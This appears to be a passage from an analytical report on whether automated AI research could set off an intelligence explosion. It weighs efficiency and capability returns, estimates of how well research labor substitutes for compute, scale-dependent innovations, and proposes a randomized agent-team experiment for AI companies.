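The growth rate of the time horizon, g_h, is 1.93, or a doubling every 131 days. The share of that growth due to software, s, is 0.46, and the growth rate of research staff, g_R, is 0.86. The term k describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. If k is 1.31, Tadepalli's value, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The formula then gives about 3.5, well above the threshold.

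Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of them, which in this model means an explosion. Only efficiency was insufficient in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

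Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. The other five inputs together account for 24%, and the rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

The 45% is probably too low. In nearly all the simulations, efficiency grows 1.5- to 7.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold falls outside that range, as does one of the four estimates Tadepalli pooled, which is 9% a year and covers only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The range is too narrow because Tadepalli averaged the sources' margins of error and left out the disagreement between sources. Using only the 9% estimate would give efficiency returns of about 0.1. Dropping it and splitting its weight between the other two training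 estimates would give 1.24.

The capability figure is also weakly supported. Tadepalli estimated k from just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. But even with Tadepalli's lowest value of k and the other inputs unchanged, the capability returns are about 1.4. The bigger worry is that METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clear scope. If AI improves more slowly at research that needs judgment, capability could be the bottleneck.

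Skeptics can object that the model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Proponents can object that it always leaves some tasks to people, so it can't describe full automation. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. Tadepalli acknowledges all of these limits.

### A trend break that would count

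Neither side has said how much faster efficiency would have to improve to change its mind. A reasonable standard is that all of the following should happen at one company:

- Efficiency doubles at least twice as often as it did on average over the previous two years. If it had been tripling each year, it would have to grow ninefold.
- The faster rate lasts at least a year and is no slower in the second half than in the first.
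- R&D compute stays within about 10% of its level at the start of the year.
- The number of human researchers also stays within about 10%.

The length requirement is meant to exclude one-time jumps. A single tenfold gain, like the one from early reasoning models, would turn an ordinary threefold year into a thirtyfold one. If the jump came early in the year, the second half would be slower than the first. A jump late in the year could still pass, so a second fast year would be much stronger evidence.

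The limits on compute and staff matter because growth in either could produce much of the break. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, quadrupling R&D compute would make software progress 1.87 times as fast. Anthropic's total compute spending is roughly quadrupling each year, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. Doubling the human staff would make software progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast, depending on how much the new researchers duplicate work.

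This is a demanding standard. Suppose r is 1 and extra researchers don't duplicate one another's work. With fixed compute and staff and no growing help from AI, progress would slow to a third of its starting pace by the time efficiency had tripled. Even a steady pace for a year would therefore be striking, because AI's growing help would have to offset the whole slowdown.

Since no leading company is likely to freeze its compute, a weaker version may be more useful. It would let R&D compute and staff keep growing, but no faster than before. A doubled rate of efficiency growth would then be good evidence that AI was speeding up the research, though not that the loop could continue without new chips. Small departures from this condition would be easy to correct for. If R&D compute growth rose from threefold to fourfold a year, for example, the extra compute would make software progress only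 about 14% faster by the end of the first year.

Current public data could not reliably detect either version. A change from threefold to ninefold growth fits within Epoch AI's interval of 2- to 50-fold. Some errors would affect both years equally and cancel out, but a different choice of models or tests could still create a false change of that size or hide a real one.

Price data have a similar problem. Prices fall by an average of 47% a quarter, and if that decline doubled in speed, it would become 72% a quarter. Prices for newly reached scores already fall 66% a quarter, so a sample with many new scores could look almost like a trend break. Comparing scores of the same age would help, but changes in chips would still affect prices. Chip performance per dollar barely changed through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation arrived.

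METR saw no clear acceleration in the nanoGPT contest, which avoids most of these problems but is a poor guide to research at a leading company.

AI companies could detect a break much more easily. Each quarter, a company could train models of several sizes with its current methods and its methods from a year earlier, then compare how much compute each set needs to reach the same scores. Small runs would take little compute, but the company would also need some large ones to catch improvements that appear only at scale. It would also have to count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for any larger model that supplied training data. Otherwise, it could mistake a shift of compute between training stages for a gain in efficiency.

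## Whether more research labor can replace compute

Even an exact record of past efficiency gains would not show how fast the gains could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Skeptics think the wait for experiments would soon limit what extra research labor could add. In the CES formula, they think σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is well below 1. Economists can estimate σ from what companies buy, but the main attempt to do this for AI companies gave two opposite answers.

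### Inferring the elasticity from prices

A company that keeps its research costs as low as possible will shift toward whichever input becomes cheaper, and σ determines how far. The CES formula implies that

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If chips become ten times cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 0.5, the company will use 3.2 times as much compute per researcher, and compute will take a smaller share of its budget. If σ is 2, it will use 100 times as much, and compute's share will rise. An economist can therefore plot one side of the equation against the other for many companies and years, and read σ from the slope.

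Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, mostly between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the data company PitchBook, and compute prices came from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

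Data on research compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

### Two models, two answers

The simpler of the two models, which treats labor and units of compute as the inputs to research, gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. They would do that if compute and labor were easy to substitute for each other, so abundant labor should be able to make up for scarce chips.

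The other model counts near-frontier experiments instead of units of compute. These are experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. They became more expensive relative to wages because the largest runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The model's estimate of σ is −0.10, which is below the lowest possible value of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

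Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | σ with units of compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but in the last row the simpler model's estimate falls below 1. A σ of 0.89 means a ρ of −0.12, which with equal weights would limit software progress to about 300 times its present pace. That ceiling is still very high, but the drop shows how much the estimate most favorable to proponents depends on a choice about chip prices.

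The estimate most favorable to skeptics has a worse problem. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the key input. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression. In effect, the regression tests whether headcount responded to relative prices among companies with similar training compute. It barely did, perhaps because experiments and people have to grow together, or because these companies were hiring as fast as they could regardless of wages. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the fixed ratio could make this estimate "badly wrong."

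The ratio looks doubtful because Epoch AI's later reconstruction of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that final training runs used only about a tenth of R&D compute. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the slope, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was stable. The two estimates are therefore poor evidence about the true value of σ. They are more useful for showing that the disagreement is about whether research needs computation in general or experiments near the size of the largest models.

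### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Davidson's essay for Forethought came out before these estimates, when skeptics had to use figures from manufacturing. He argues that both inputs would grow during an explosion, because better software lets the same chips run more experiments, so a ceiling calculated with one input fixed would be too low.

This reply fails if only near-frontier experiments matter for progress. But Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. If hardware were fixed, the largest runs would also stop growing, so the number of near-frontier experiments could at least stop falling.

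Josephson (2025) replies in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a test on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips is small compared with GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. Companies may have kept finding improvements because their mid-sized experiments kept growing, and a fixed stock of chips would not allow that growth.

Davidson also expects automated researchers to waste fewer experiments. Skeptics reply that this saving is limited because once every experiment is as efficient as possible, the number that can be run is fixed again, while each new idea takes more experiments to find.

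Some evidence also suggests that AI agents have been bad at rationing compute. *MLS-Bench* (2026) includes five pretraining tasks in which an agent normally gets three full-sized runs of a 345-million-parameter model. In one experiment, agents could instead divide the compute for the first two runs among tests of any size. This gave them more options, but their results generally got worse. Of five models, only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its compute budget. Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and still did worse. However, these are early-2026 models, and in the later TasteVal tests the best model needed less than half as much compute as human experts did.

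Davidson also argues that economists typically estimate ρ in the CES formula from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Longer-run estimates tend to show easier substitution. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses need time to invent production methods that suit a newly abundant input. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganize AI research in days or weeks.

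That argument weakens both sides' forecasts. If the formula is unreliable far outside the data, it can't support a ρ near zero any better than a ρ of −1. Replacing compute with labor could even get harder as labor grows, because researchers would use the easiest substitutes first. They may also need experiments to find new ways of doing research, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run.

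The borrowed estimates also account for the number of workers but not for how smart they are. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. A skeptic can object that these are only eight guesses, and that the best researchers may owe part of their record to having more compute than their colleagues.

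Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better programs around existing models or better training data, and that only one of them needs to avoid the compute limit. But generating and testing training data also takes compute. He also finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up software progress by less than tenfold, though he concedes that a skeptic could accept a low limit on the speedup.

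He is less confident than the list of replies might suggest. In 2025 he estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Anson Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar event at about 15% in Epoch AI's newsletter, so the two disagree more about the mechanism than about the odds.

### Innovations that need scale

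The transformer seems to be the most important scale-dependent innovation, meaning one that saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both designs at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Their fitted curves imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute.

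Most of the other changes tested saved less than half the compute, and the savings hardly depended on scale. The gains also overlapped: at small scale, multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 10^22 operations and added estimates for innovations they had not tested. That amount of compute matches the 2023 trend for notable models, though the largest training runs used far more. The total gain since 2012 was 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. Ho and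 colleagues had attributed only about 20% of past gains to the transformer in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

At 10^16 operations, the same innovations save only about 20-fold, or four doublings instead of twelve. The yearly gain over that period falls from 2.1-fold to 1.3-fold. If estimates of r shrank in the same proportion, the estimate based on threefold efficiency growth would fall from 1.28 to 0.47, and the one based on tenfold growth from 2.68 to 0.99. This is only a rough indication, because 10^16 operations is a minuscule training run today. But it shows how r could be well above 1 when measured while compute is growing, yet fall below 1 once that growth stops.

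Mixture-of-experts models may strengthen the case. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design saves a constant factor of two. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two other studies that found the saving grows with compute, though they differ on its size. One estimates a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold saving at 10^20.

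All these totals are uncertain. The experiments took three days on eight old chips, and the 2023 figures extrapolate the results by several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two designs' slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, even when the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 operations. The study also leaves out reasoning and reinforcement learning. Tillman suspects that the gain from reinforcement learning depends on scale too, since it works poorly on models too weak to succeed at the task even occasionally. But nobody has measured how that gain varies with compute.

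Scale-dependence would be a particular problem for a million agents sharing a fixed stock of chips, because they could run few large experiments. A method whose advantage grows as steeply as the transformer's and reaches tenfold in a full-sized training run would have only a 1.7-fold advantage in a test with a hundredth of the compute. In a test with a thousandth, it would need about 45% more compute than the method it was meant to replace, and an agent that looked only at that result would discard it.

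Tillman notes that scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger computers allow new kinds of improvement, past progress at smaller scales may be a poor guide to how many remain. If an explosion began after several more years of chip purchases, the agents might have many more methods left to discover. This wouldn't help them find those methods in small tests, but it weakens any forecast that simply extends past progress.

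### Extrapolating from small experiments

Proponents answer that a method doesn't have to look good in a small test if its advantage grows predictably with scale. An agent could test the hypothetical method above at several small sizes, see the gap closing, and extrapolate. The transformer's advantage was even easier to detect, because it beat the LSTM even in tiny runs. Its inventors trained it with roughly 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than today's largest models use.

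Whitfill and Wu represent this possibility in their near-frontier model with a multiplier, x. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of the largest as from the largest, x is 1,000, and the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x does not change their conclusion. But if automated researchers got steadily better at extrapolating, x would rise, which would have the same effect as buying more chips.

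Extrapolating from small models to larger ones can go wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used relatively small models to estimate how developers should divide extra compute between a bigger model and more data. The split they recommended was close to optimal at the sizes they tested, but at larger sizes it included too little data and wasted more and more compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small models and partly to mistakes in counting parameters and setting up the training, some of which a more careful team might have avoided.

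Other methods work less well at large scale than small tests suggest. Tillman cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but hurt sufficiently large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The AI researchers Forethought interviewed were unsure how far many small experiments could replace a few large ones.

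DeepSeek-V3 is a more encouraging case for proponents. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Josephson accepts that this shows progress is possible with limited hardware, but says DeepSeek's most valuable methods depended on scale.

The well-known successes are a biased sample, because they include only methods that somebody noticed. If small tests had led researchers to reject a design better than the transformer, nobody would know. The past therefore shows that small experiments can reveal major innovations, but not what proportion they miss.

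### Experiments in 2026

Whitfill and Wu planned to measure the elasticity with randomized trials, and Ho and Whitfill had proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. No one appears to have published such a trial by early December 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues still cited the 2025 estimates when they discussed experiment compute as a possible bottleneck. Tadepalli did the same in October and left the question to future research.

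In the nearest experiment, from July, METR (2026) had AI agents work on the nanoGPT contest and added up what they spent on tokens and experiments. METR then estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon," the budget at which human labor would have produced the same improvement. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labor for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI system's review of past entries.

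In six runs that started from the contest's March 2026 record, the horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000, even after an agent had spent more than $10,000. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of just over 1%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. This supports skeptics less than it seems to, because METR had given the agents continuous access to four groups of H100 chips, which the agents probably used wastefully. METR also judged that cheaper experiments would be unlikely to raise the best speedup the agents reached, which suggests that the agents were short of good ideas. To measure how well labor can replace compute, METR would have to keep the chips fixed and change the number of agents.

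Other studies varied resources without separating labor from compute. *AIRA_2* (2026) divides a fixed budget of chip-hours between the number of agents and the time they run. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so a company with four times the budget should use twice as many agents for twice as long. But each added agent uses its own chip, so labor and compute rise together. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains usually leveled off after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining budget on debugging and repeated experiments. More compute would have achieved little, but only because the agents' work had become poor.

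*RSIGym* (October 2026) makes it easy to change an agent's total budget while keeping everything else the same. The agent decides how to divide that budget among generating data, training models and evaluating them. But estimating σ would require separate limits on the agent's own thinking and on its experiments.

### A test that a company could run

An AI company could give teams of agents four weeks to make its current training recipe more efficient. It would randomly assign each team a number of agents and a number of chips. The table shows how much faster than the baseline each kind of team should progress under three values of ρ, if labor and compute have equal weight and the baseline resembles the company's usual mix.

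| Agents | Chips | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 64 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 64 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 640 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If teams of 100 agents progressed six to ten times as fast as the baseline, the skeptics' main objection would be much weaker. If they progressed only twice as fast, and no faster than teams of ten, compute would already be the limit, and millions more agents would hardly help. The teams with ten times as much labor and compute show how much the agents duplicate one another's work. If those teams progressed only five times as fast instead of ten, the company should expect the teams of 100 to progress about 5, 3.5 and 1.6 times as fast as the baseline.

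The company would then test each team's best method in a much larger run. If a team divided its chip time equally among 100 experiments, each would use about 430 chip-hours, and a three-day test on 1,000 chips would be almost 170 times larger. If the big teams' advantage disappeared in that test, their extra labor would have found only improvements that work at small scale. If the advantage remained, the skeptics' argument that improvements depend on scale would be weaker, at least for methods of this kind.

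With five teams of each type, the experiments would need about $7 million of compute at $2.50 per chip-hour. Agents would cost about $1.6 million at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues reported, and the 20 larger tests would cost about $3.6 million. The total is roughly $12 million, or $27 million if the agents cost ten times as much. By comparison, OpenAI may spend about $25 billion on R&D compute this year.

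A well-funded outside group could afford this version, but it would have to start from a public recipe. That recipe would probably still lack easy improvements that the leading companies found long ago, so extra labor would look more useful than it is at the frontier. Outsiders also can't use the companies' unreleased models.

The teams would also be unable to afford the largest tests. Epoch AI's midpoint estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run is $390 million, so testing one method at a tenth of that size would cost about $39 million. An AI company already does large trial runs before training a new model, and could include the teams' best methods in them at little extra cost. It could also publish how the teams' progress compared without revealing what they found.

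Five teams of each type may not be enough to tell a ρ of −0.2 from zero, because a lucky discovery could easily turn a sixfold result into a tenfold one. With 1,000 agents on the same 64 chips, the predicted results would be about tenfold and 32-fold, which are much easier to tell apart. Five such teams would add about $13 million for agents at the same hourly price, and less than $2 million for chips and the larger tests.
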